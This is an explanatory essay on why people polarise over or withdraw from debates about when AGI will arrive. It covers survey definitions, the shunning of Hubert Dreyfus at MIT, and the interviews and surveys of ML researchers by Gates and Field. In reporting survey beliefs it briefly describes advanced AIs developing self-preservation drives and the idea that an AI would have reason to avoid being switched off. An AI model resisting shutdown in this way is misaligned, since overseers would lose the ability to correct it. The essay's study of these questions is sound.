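# Polarisation and disengagement in debates over when artificial general intelligence will arrive

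## How a belief about AGI's arrival can lead people to engage or withdraw

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Some people who build, study or regulate AI expect it within a few years, others late in this century. Some think it already exists, and some regard the idea as confused. The split is older than today's chatbots. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* because some people worried about highly capable machines while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction.

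People in the field call an estimate of AGI's arrival a *timeline*. Ideally it is a probability distribution over arrival dates, but in conversation people usually give a single year. A "short" timeline means AGI within about ten years, and a "long" one means several decades or more. A student who expects AGI in 2029 and one who expects it in 2090 have different reasons for choosing a thesis, and may have little patience with each other's choice.

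Polarisation is the clustering of beliefs into distant camps, so that a person's view on one question predicts their views on others. A wide spread of timelines does not by itself amount to polarisation. In a fully polarised field, you could guess from someone's forecast of 2090 what they think about regulation, the motives of AI companies and the chance of catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two clusters of this kind among 111 experts. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other camp, and it can grow even when beliefs do not change. One symptom is the word "doomer", which rivals use to deride effective altruists, according to *The AI safety debate is confusing*, Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide to the factions. Effective altruists belong to a movement for doing as much good as possible, and many of them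 now worry about AI.

Most of these disputes involve two overlapping research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety developed around the dangers of very capable future systems, including existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. AI ethics developed around the present social harms of AI, such as bias in software that sorts job applications.

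### What the forecasts of 2026 put a date on

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the most exacting recent definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, said 2047.

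The "supposing" tends to drop out in retelling. Multiply through, and the experts' figures come to roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the year in which they would call AGI more likely than not lies later than the headline. (A footnote in the same publication describes the event as AI beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a different bar again.)

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish at the main machine-learning venues about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It ran its latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the researchers surveyed gave even odds of such AI arriving by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 round.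 They gave 2098 as the year in which every occupation would be automatable.

Those two answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the researchers surveyed put it 56 years later. A difference between optimists and pessimists cannot account for the gap, because the organisers assign respondents to variants of a question at random, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. Portfolio reports that the organisers do not know why the gap is so large, though definitions and phrasing may explain part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this sensitivity to framing among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the chance that optimists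 about the field are over-represented.

Other forecasters use definitions of AGI that are easier to meet. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the essayist Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately estimates a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. Someone who shared all his forecasts but used "AGI" to mean the point when offices have visibly changed would name a year in the 2040s and appear to disagree with him.

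The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives much of its attention to an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would lay off its human programmers before it gave up AI for coding. The group's timelines had shortened slightly by that update, but the milestone concerns only one occupation, so a reader who takes its date as a date for AGI has misread the forecast.

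The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the poll's definition of AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. "A wide range" is a much lower bar than "every occupation", so a researcher could say without contradiction that AGI in Cybernews's sense is already here and that AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense is 24 years away. If one researcher made only the first claim and another made only the second, they might mistakenly think they disagreed.

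Differing definitions therefore explain only part of the disagreement. AI Impacts' event is harder than the Forecasting Research Institute's, since it covers every task and allows no extra cost, yet its date is eight years earlier. Definitions cannot explain a difference in that direction, so who answered and how the organisers put the question must also matter. Experts also disagree when the event is fairly well defined. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (a famous set of hard problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% and another quarter at 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

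Two people who want to find out whether they disagree about what words mean or about the world can look for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. Researchers sometimes do this formally in an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design and carry out together to find out why they disagree.

Even the real disagreement does not divide people neatly into believers and sceptics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Alexander has a short timeline but still puts a quarter of his probability on dates after 2045. The panel's median expert has a long one but still gives AGI about a one in five chance of arriving by 2039. They differ less in what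 they think possible than the labels "short" and "long" suggest. AI Impacts asks readers to treat the dates in its survey as rough estimates and not to act on the exact numbers.

### Why people withdraw

Belief-driven disengagement means withdrawing from a question, a field or a conversation because of what one believes about when or whether AGI will arrive. An observer sees only that a person is not paying attention, not replying or not working on the subject, and the reasons for this can have almost nothing in common.

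A person may withdraw from work on AGI without thinking it worthless, if other work seems more useful. Someone who expects AGI in eighty years may decide that work on its dangers can wait, and that anything done with today's tools may be obsolete by then. Someone who expects it in three years may pass over a research programme that needs fifteen. Believing that AGI is dangerous does not settle these choices, because they also depend on what else the person could do. The median researcher in AI Impacts' latest round put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10%, while in a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio observes that these results are compatible, since a researcher can take an extreme risk seriously while working on other problems.

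People who believe AGI is coming also limit the time they spend debating sceptics. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Three AI Pills* sorts people by the AI capabilities they take seriously. He argues that it is no longer reasonable to doubt that AI will soon do far more than it does today. When a position depends on such doubt, he advises readers to point this out and "engage or not engage" accordingly. To someone who regards the question as closed, debating it looks like a waste of time. But when believers withdraw, sceptics leave the debate too, and the believers may miss arguments they have not heard.

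Other people object to the debate itself on moral or political grounds. They think talk of AGI serves the companies that sell it by making their products sound powerful and drawing attention away from what those products already do to people. According to Texas Public Radio, some people in AI ethics argue that focusing on a hypothetical superintelligence distracts from present harms and from who is responsible for them. People with this view may decline to give a timeline because they think arguing about the date concedes that AGI is coming. Surveys will tend to miss them. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' survey, knows of a few researchers who declined to take part for reasons related to their opinions. A very small informal poll suggested that such researchers might make up a tenth of non-respondents, though AI Impacts thinks that figure is too high.

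Then there is social cost. A researcher may find a question important, and worth an afternoon, and stay away because colleagues would think less of anyone who took it up. The worry can be about a grant or a job, or only about looking foolish at lunch. Mowshowitz gives an example from his own side of the argument. He thinks it rather likely that very advanced AI would find physical capabilities that nobody now expects, and he has mostly stopped saying so, because critics seize on such claims to dismiss his whole case and him with it. (He gives another reason as well: his argument does not need them.)

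Withdrawal can be reasonable. Nobody can work on everything, and a specialist in medical imaging has no duty to think about AGI. People who refuse to debate on terms they believe an interested party has set are engaging in ordinary politics. A junior researcher without a permanent post who avoids an unpopular subject may be right that it is risky. Any harm usually comes when many people in a field withdraw. If everyone does, nobody examines the question, and outsiders may mistake the silence for a considered verdict.

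Someone who spends years writing detailed arguments that AGI is far away is a sceptic but is deeply engaged in the debate. People can also be disengaged without being sceptical. In 2023 AI Impacts asked its respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them little or very little gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample, so their lack of attention did not reflect a dismissal of the risk.

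### How a group gets into the reasoning

Social penalties influence what people say and do. Groups can also influence what people believe, and those people may not notice any pressure.

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people judge risk, has investigated identity-protective reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether accepting it would lower their standing in their own group. In his best-known experiment, he and his colleagues showed people a small table of numbers and asked what it implied. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers got the answer right more often, whatever their politics. When the same numbers were about a ban on carrying handguns, being good with numbers helped mainly when the right answer supported a person's own side, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most. Later attempts to replicate the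 finding about numeracy have had mixed results. Kahan's explanation is that even intelligent people can reason this way, because one voter's opinion of gun laws changes no law but can lose that voter friends. The same is true of most people's opinions about AGI. A lecturer's forecast will not make AGI arrive sooner, but it may affect the lecturer's standing in the department.

In boundary work, members of a field together mark some people or topics as outside legitimate science. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in 1983. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science and described it differently depending on whom he wanted to exclude. He presented science as practical and grounded in experiment when arguing against the clergy, but as pure inquiry that needed no practical use when distinguishing it from engineering.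 In AI, people can use the phrase "science fiction" to exclude a topic in this way, but they can also use it as an honest assessment of a bad argument. The phrase alone does not show which they mean, though a speaker who goes on to say what is wrong with the argument is more likely to be assessing it honestly.

Deference means adopting a belief because people you trust hold it, without checking the reasons yourself. Alexander openly does a little of this when he keeps some probability for dates after 2045, partly because some people he considers smart seem to find them possible. Everyone defers about most things, and a newcomer who defers to a good forecaster will probably do better than one who works it all out alone. The danger is that people mistake repeated opinions for independent ones. If forty people in an office hold a timeline of 2030 and thirty-eight of them took it from the other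 two, it will feel as if forty people reached that view independently when only two did.

### A test for telling the reasons apart

People usually give the most respectable reason they have for staying away, and it may be the true one. A useful test is whether the person would re-engage if their belief about timelines changed but their group's attitude did not. Someone who stayed away because AGI seemed eighty years off should come back on learning that it is probably ten years away, even if all their colleagues still ridicule the subject. If they would stay away regardless, their belief about timelines was not the reason.

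The test does not separate the two remaining reasons for withdrawing, which are rejecting the terms of the debate and fearing for one's reputation. They can be told apart by considering what a person would do if the group's attitude changed but their own belief did not. A researcher who feared for their reputation would return as soon as the subject became respectable, but a critic who thinks AGI talk is a sales pitch would not, and might well object more loudly once everyone had joined in.

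The test is hard to apply in practice because beliefs seldom change on their own. Where identity-protective reasoning or deference is involved, the group also partly shapes the belief. Someone who says they would gladly work on AGI if they thought it was near may be sincere, but may also belong to a group in which nobody could come to think that. The best evidence about motives comes from people whose timelines changed when their colleagues' did not, and from differences between what people say in public and in private. Without either, we can only guess.

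## The shunning of Hubert Dreyfus, 1961 to 1972

In the earliest well-documented case of disengagement over the prospects of AI, the optimists withdrew. Early successes had convinced many AI researchers that machines would soon match human thought. In the 1960s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began to avoid Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher on their campus who told them they were wrong.

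In a talk in November 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said that machines already existed that could think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. This was a forecast of AGI, though nobody yet used the term. He then predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics valued. He also predicted that within the same period most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

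Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT. His first publication on AI was a half-page objection to a talk that Simon gave in the spring of 1961. His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. According to the philosopher Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through Stuart to evaluate the AI research that Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell were leading.

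### Why Dreyfus thought the early successes would not continue

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He repeatedly found quick success on easy tasks, followed by a slowdown that nobody had predicted. US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary, but some leading researchers now doubted that good automatic translation was possible. A chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved geometry theorems, claimed in 1960 that hardly an expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen.

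To find the cause of the slowdown, Dreyfus looked at a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player first notices that an opposing rook is undefended, then works out, move by move, how to exploit this. Programs could do the second step, which Dreyfus called "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves estimated that a human considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, so Dreyfus thought it impossible that the player had found the rook by checking every piece and its defenders in turn. He inferred that the look of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to it. He called this "zeroing in" and attributed it to "fringe consciousness", a marginal awareness of things that a person never examines one by one.

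Dreyfus thought people had two other abilities that programs lacked. The first was telling what is essential to a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its way through logic problems, but before it ran they had sorted its twelve operations into eight essential ones and four inessential ones. Dreyfus concluded that the programmers had supplied the insight themselves. The second was tolerating ambiguity. He borrowed the sentence "The box was in the pen" from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation. A reader who knows that a child has been looking for a toy box understands at once that the pen is a playpen. Bar-Hillel thought no computer could hold all the facts needed for such cases, and Dreyfus added that no computer could search them in time.

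If expertise depends on know-how that nobody has written down as rules, success on tasks that need only rules is poor evidence that machines will succeed at other tasks. Dreyfus accused the researchers of treating intelligence as a single continuous scale, on which any improvement brought them closer to the human level. By that reasoning, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. He also compared them to alchemists, who had obtained mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold.

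Dreyfus also made the much stronger claim that digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems but would make only limited progress in complex formal games such as chess and go. He called everyday activities, including understanding natural language and recognising varied or distorted patterns, "totally intractable" for them. Significant progress in these activities would, he argued, need "computers of an entirely different sort", and digital computers were near their limit. He conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but dismissed this as impractical because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long.

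### The replies, the chess match and the lunches

Paul Armer, who had hired Dreyfus at RAND, had expected an impartial review. He held the paper back for a time, then decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to suppress it. RAND issued the paper in December 1965, but the length of the delay is uncertain because Brey says Dreyfus wrote it in 1964, while other accounts say he wrote it at RAND in the summer of 1965. The first page carried a notice that the views were the author's own and that RAND reproduced such papers as a courtesy to its staff. Simon still accused Dreyfus of playing politics and resented "the RAND name attached to that garbage".

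The paper found many readers, and in June 1966 *The New Yorker* retold the story of the ten-year-old. Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, then arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against Mac Hack, a new program by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, Greenblatt had given the program fifty rules of thumb drawn from his own knowledge of chess. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, puts Mac Hack's rating at around 1600, the level of a good high-school player. Dreyfus lost, and a newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a phrase from his paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

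Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the day, not making a prediction, and his wording supports him. But the description may already have been out of date, since the Computer History Museum says that an earlier program by MIT students could beat amateurs by 1962. The remark was also part of an argument that the limits of computers were near, so his opponents could fairly ask how a stronger program affected that argument. Later retellings have been less fair to him. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, says he asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old, and CASTAC, an anthropology blog, attributes a similar belief to him. The RAND paper mentions the child only when reporting a game that had taken place.

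The match was a good spectacle but a poor test of Dreyfus's theory. Greenblatt later remarked that Dreyfus was not a particularly good player, and beating a weak player reveals little about the limits of machines. When Dreyfus complained in print, Simon told him that people "bitten by your sharp-toothed prose" were likely to bite back, and suggested that he could start to cool things down by recovering his sense of humour.

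Dreyfus remembered that his colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, confirmed this. Weizenbaum was an outspoken critic of Dreyfus's position, but he thought the treatment of him was childish and made a point of eating with him in public. He said he was the only member of the AI community who did. Weizenbaum had no stake in defending Dreyfus's ideas, but he was not a neutral witness, because he later fell out with many AI researchers over a 1976 book in which he argued that computers should never make important decisions.

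Weizenbaum rejected Dreyfus's argument, as his colleagues did, but still had lunch with him, so thinking Dreyfus wrong was not enough to make someone avoid him. Dreyfus's word "dared" suggests that people feared what their colleagues would think, although he was guessing at their motives. Some may have avoided him out of anger, since he had called their work alchemy and their optimism close to self-delusion, and had accused Simon in particular of misleading the public.

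### Papert's objections

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) answered Dreyfus's argument at length, going through his writings on AI almost line by line. Many of the memo's objections are good, but its tone is contemptuous. Papert writes that taxi drivers and his maiden Aunt Agatha hold the same conclusions as Dreyfus and express them just as well. He marked the memo as a draft, not for distribution.

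Some of Papert's criticisms concern honesty. Dreyfus had written that Newell, Shaw and Simon kept silent about the failures of their chess program, and that Simon then published a 1962 article implying that the championship was within reach. Papert replied that the article was about rules for helping people find winning combinations, and that only four months later the three men published a frank account calling chess programs mediocre. Dreyfus had quoted that account himself, a few pages after making the charge. Papert also showed that Dreyfus had cut quotations short. For example, Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying that chess machines could match the textbook moves into the middle game, but left out Wiener's next sentence, which said that when they went wrong they would "commit absurdities". Papert elsewhere claimed that Dreyfus had taken every quotation out of context,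 but the memo shows this for a few of them.

Papert also disputed Dreyfus's evidence of stagnation. He pointed out that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of early work, and that some had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs. Dreyfus had contrasted slow progress on machines that read print with rapid progress in the moon programme. Papert answered that the moon programme had about 10,000 times the budget, and that by 1968 anyone could buy several dozen kinds of print reader. Above all, he objected that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking what one a million times larger might do.

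Dreyfus's indifference to quantity led to a plain mistake. He had written that in checkers a program can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert thought it reasonable to guess that a player has only five choices at each turn, but even that makes about 95 trillion sequences. A computer examining a million a second would need three years to choose one move.

Papert found two fallacies in the more philosophical passages. He called the first the "superhuman human" fallacy. Dreyfus had argued that a program for betting on horses would sometimes fail because it could not consider every relevant fact, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod. But human gamblers miss such facts too, so the example shows only that computers are not infallible. The second was the "unthinkable" fallacy, in which Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine a procedure as evidence that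 none existed. He had claimed, for instance, that a computer would go round in circles if the meaning of each word depended on the meanings of the others. Papert answered with the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, but school algebra gives x = 100 and y = 1.

The equations show that a computer can solve some problems involving mutual dependence. They do not show how to write a program that understands English, and Papert did not claim that they did. He agreed that ambiguity was a serious practical problem, and he had no general solution to it.

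### What later machines did to both arguments

Dreyfus was right about the dates. No computer was world chess champion in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. Most theories in psychology did not turn into programs either. He was also largely right that researchers would not extend their early programs to ordinary language by writing more rules. Several of his once radical opinions had become mainstream by the early 1990s, and in 2007 he said, "I figure I won and it's over."

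Dreyfus's stronger claims have not held up well. In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of university lecture slides, Wollowski (2024) judges that neural networks now outperform humans in all four fields where Dreyfus saw stagnation, except problem solving. This is a lecturer's summary, and the exception is a judgement from May 2024. But Dreyfus had said that digital computers could make no significant progress in translating natural language or recognising varied patterns. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by programmers, do both on digital computers. Programs have also beaten the best human players at chess and go. Deep Blue, which played chess, relied heavily on the brute-force counting out that Dreyfus thought would not be enough. It ran on hardware far beyond anything available in 1965, which supports Papert's complaint about capacity. AlphaGo Zero, a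 later go program, uses pattern recognition to evaluate positions, as Wollowski notes, and this looks rather more like zeroing in.

Dreyfus argued that know-how could not be spelled out as rules, and a defender could say that neural networks succeeded because researchers stopped trying to do so. That would support his diagnosis of the programs he examined, but not his claim that the digital computer itself was the obstacle. Papert's foresight was no better on this point. He mocked as "romantic" those who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Today's neural networks, which start from random settings and adjust themselves during training, are closer to that idea than to the programs he was defending.

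### Whether the shunning delayed anything

There is little sign that shunning Dreyfus kept AI researchers from recognising their field's problems, though nobody can know what would have happened if they had treated him better. They already knew about the difficulties he described, and he took much of his evidence from their own papers. Papert names seven people, himself included, who had worked on problems of ambiguity within ten miles of Dreyfus. Insiders could also say discouraging things and be heard. Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary for translation, concluded that the outlook for fully automatic translation was grim, and his laboratory at Harvard dropped its work on Russian as a result. The field treated Dreyfus very differently. He was an outsider and he was rude, and the record does not show which counted for more.

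Dreyfus also had no method that others could have adopted sooner. He recommended collaboration between people and computers for the near future, which Bar-Hillel and Oettinger had already proposed, and non-digital machines for the long run. A laboratory that followed his long-run advice would have abandoned the kind of computer that later succeeded. A more welcoming field might have turned to learning from examples earlier, and some student may have sensed the mood at MIT and chosen a safer topic, but no evidence for either has come to light. In any case, the computers of the time were far too small for today's methods.

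The documented loss is more modest. Huston Smith, another MIT philosopher, relied on Dreyfus to argue that human and artificial intelligence differ fundamentally, and he repeated the claim that a checkers program could look twenty moves ahead. Papert remarked that any of his first-year students would gladly have shown Smith why this was absurd, but Smith had not asked one, and Papert put the correction in a memo he marked as not for distribution. Dreyfus took his case to general readers, and in 1972 Harper & Row published *What Computers Can't Do*.

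## Machine-learning researchers who thought AGI too distant to study

In the 1960s, AI researchers at MIT avoided Hubert Dreyfus because he doubted that machines would soon match people. By the 1990s, a researcher was more likely to lose standing by predicting that machines soon would.

Failed predictions and funding cuts brought about the change. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the body that funded university science in Britain. He was most critical of the attempt to connect specialised automation with computer models of the brain by building general-purpose robots. After his report, the British government withdrew most of its support for AI. American defence money also became scarcer. In the 1980s companies revived the field by selling expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. At a meeting in 1984 two senior researchers, Marvin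 Minsky and Roger Schank, warned that enthusiasm had become excessive and that an "AI winter" would follow. The market for the special computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987, and more funding cuts came soon after.

Researchers who wanted grants learned to make more modest claims, and many stopped calling their work artificial intelligence and called it machine learning or pattern recognition instead. They also judged progress on narrow tasks such as labelling images, where they could measure whether a program did better than last year's. They had no such measure of progress towards general intelligence. In the early 2000s, the few people who still pursued that goal adopted the term "artificial general intelligence", partly because "AI" no longer implied it.

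AGI remained a disreputable subject for a long time. One researcher recalled that raising AGI safety at a large technology company's AI laboratory was a faux pas, even over lunch, because it distracted people, implied that their work was harmful, and marked the speaker as a member of an online crowd that colleagues disliked. The stigma persisted in universities in August and September 2025, when Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the idea of AI rapidly improving itself risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A scientist at a leading AI company said that academics felt they could not discuss the subject for fear of losing funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, in which people who do not criticise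 seem not to know enough.

These accounts show that people expected a penalty, but not how often anyone received one. The doctoral student and the professor also agreed to be interviewed about the subject they called risky, so they were not completely silent out of fear.

### Andrew Ng's comparison with Mars

The best-known argument for leaving the subject alone came from Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who was then chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. According to Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might be dying of pollution in crowded Martian colonies centuries from now, and AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he saw no productive way to work on either problem today. In *Is AI an existential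 threat to humanity?*, Ng added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to other people starting committees on killer robots but did not want to join one himself.

Ng claimed that dangerous AI was very far away and that nobody could do anything useful about it yet. A person who believes both has a good reason to work on something else, and should return to the subject if either belief changes. Ng did not claim that dangerous AI was impossible.

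Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars also depends on early warning. Overpopulation builds up visibly over generations, so the colonists would have decades to respond. If AI improved quickly in the last stages before AGI, or if learning to control it took longer than the warning lasted, waiting could be a mistake even for someone who thought AGI was distant. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, instead likened the field to people planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. In his version, the researchers are trying to reach the destination, so preparing for arrival is part of their job. The danger Ng described as "turning evil" is also easier to dismiss than the main worry in AI safety, which is that a capable machine might pursue a badly chosen goal without any malice.

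Most researchers did not share Ng's timeline. In 2016, they gave AI Impacts a date of 2061 for machines outperforming humans at every task, which was only 45 years away. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that even in 2016 they gave much later dates for automating every occupation, so their views could seem close to Ng's or far from his depending on how the question was worded. But if 2061 is close to what they believed, distance alone does not explain why so few of them studied the subject.

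### What researchers told Vael Gates

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the Stanford postdoctoral fellow Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers about their reasons. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted work to two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes the interviews as paid Zoom conversations of 40 to 60 minutes. The invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety, so it should not have put off people who disliked that subject. But few people replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people.

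Gates described AGI as a very general system that could perhaps replace all current human jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said that humanity would build it. Of those 73, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range; some gave more than one answer. About a quarter of the whole sample thus expected AGI within 50 years. Another 22% thought it would never happen, most often because they could not see current progress leading to it.

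Gates then presented them with the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five accepted it at some point. Those who objected often gave reasons that do not depend on AGI being far away, saying that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of development, that testing would catch it, or that humans do not share each other's goals perfectly either.

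Few participants wanted to work on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Gates asked some of them whether they might research it, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. The share in the whole sample was probably lower, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Those who were not interested said they had other priorities, had the wrong skills, were too far from the forefront, or would need to see examples of the problem in current systems.

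That last group resembles Ng, since they wanted something to work on. The others seem to regard the problem as somebody else's job. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, Rob Bensinger argues that the field's inaction rests less on confidence that AGI is far off than on an unstated assumption that things go well by default, so researchers see no need to change anything until the evidence of danger is overwhelming. Bensinger was not neutral, since he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI. But what Gates heard fits Bensinger's explanation at least as well as Ng's. The evidence is rough, because Gates did not ask everyone the same questions, and one person sorted most of the answers into categories without a systematic check.

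Five to six months later, 51% of the participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do anything new at work. These figures are self-reported, and Gates had no comparison group of researchers who had not been interviewed. Taken at face value, they suggest that researchers can change their minds about AGI without changing what they work on.

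### Severin Field's survey of 111 experts

Field wanted to know which objections went together. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, about 100 were doctoral students in machine learning, and about 20 were LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the study.

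He defined AGI as "AI systems that are better at STEM research than the best human scientists", possibly with other advanced abilities. To write the survey, he used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from transcripts of 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned them into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Field found two clusters of belief. People in the first, which he called "AI as a controllable tool", thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe was overstated and that humans could always turn off an AI that misbehaved. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People in the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

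The two clusters are looser than camps. Field connected two beliefs when the correlation between them was at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also agreed with views from both clusters. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both.

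One of the nine statements, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", was close to Ng's position, and 42% of respondents agreed with it. The mean rating was 1.86 among safety researchers, 3.18 among academics and 2.93 among people in industry. Since 3 is the midpoint, academics and industry staff were divided rather than dismissive. The statement combines a date with a judgement about what deserves worry, so someone who expects AGI in 60 years and thinks that is soon enough to worry about would disagree with it, as would someone who expects AGI next year.

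The comparison by profession is based on very few people. The safety researchers' nine mean ratings are all multiples of one seventh, allowing for rounding (1.86 is 13 divided by 7), which suggests that there were seven of them. If one safety researcher had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's mean would have risen from 1.86 to 2.43. The industry means fit a group of 14 in the same way. Field's percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 respondents, not 111, so some people probably never stated their profession.

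A rough calculation suggests that the gap between safety researchers and academics is still wider than chance would usually produce. But the gap is not very informative, because people who think AGI is too distant to worry about seldom apply for AI safety fellowships.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains the lack of concern

The least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Field suggests that some scepticism may therefore come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If he is right, explaining the arguments to sceptics might change their minds.

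He measured familiarity by asking people how well they knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different final goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals. For example, an AI trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both have reason to avoid being switched off. Another was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

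At least 37% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, although Field writes in his abstract that only 21% "had heard of" it. The 21% are those who said they knew the idea well or fairly well. A table later in the paper combines experts who had never heard of it with those who had only heard of it, and this group makes up 63%. The remaining 37% knew at least a little about it. The true figure must be higher than 37%, because some of the 63% had heard of it too.

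The link between familiarity and concern is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated is −0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers know the vocabulary and are worried almost by definition, so even a handful of them could produce much of this correlation.

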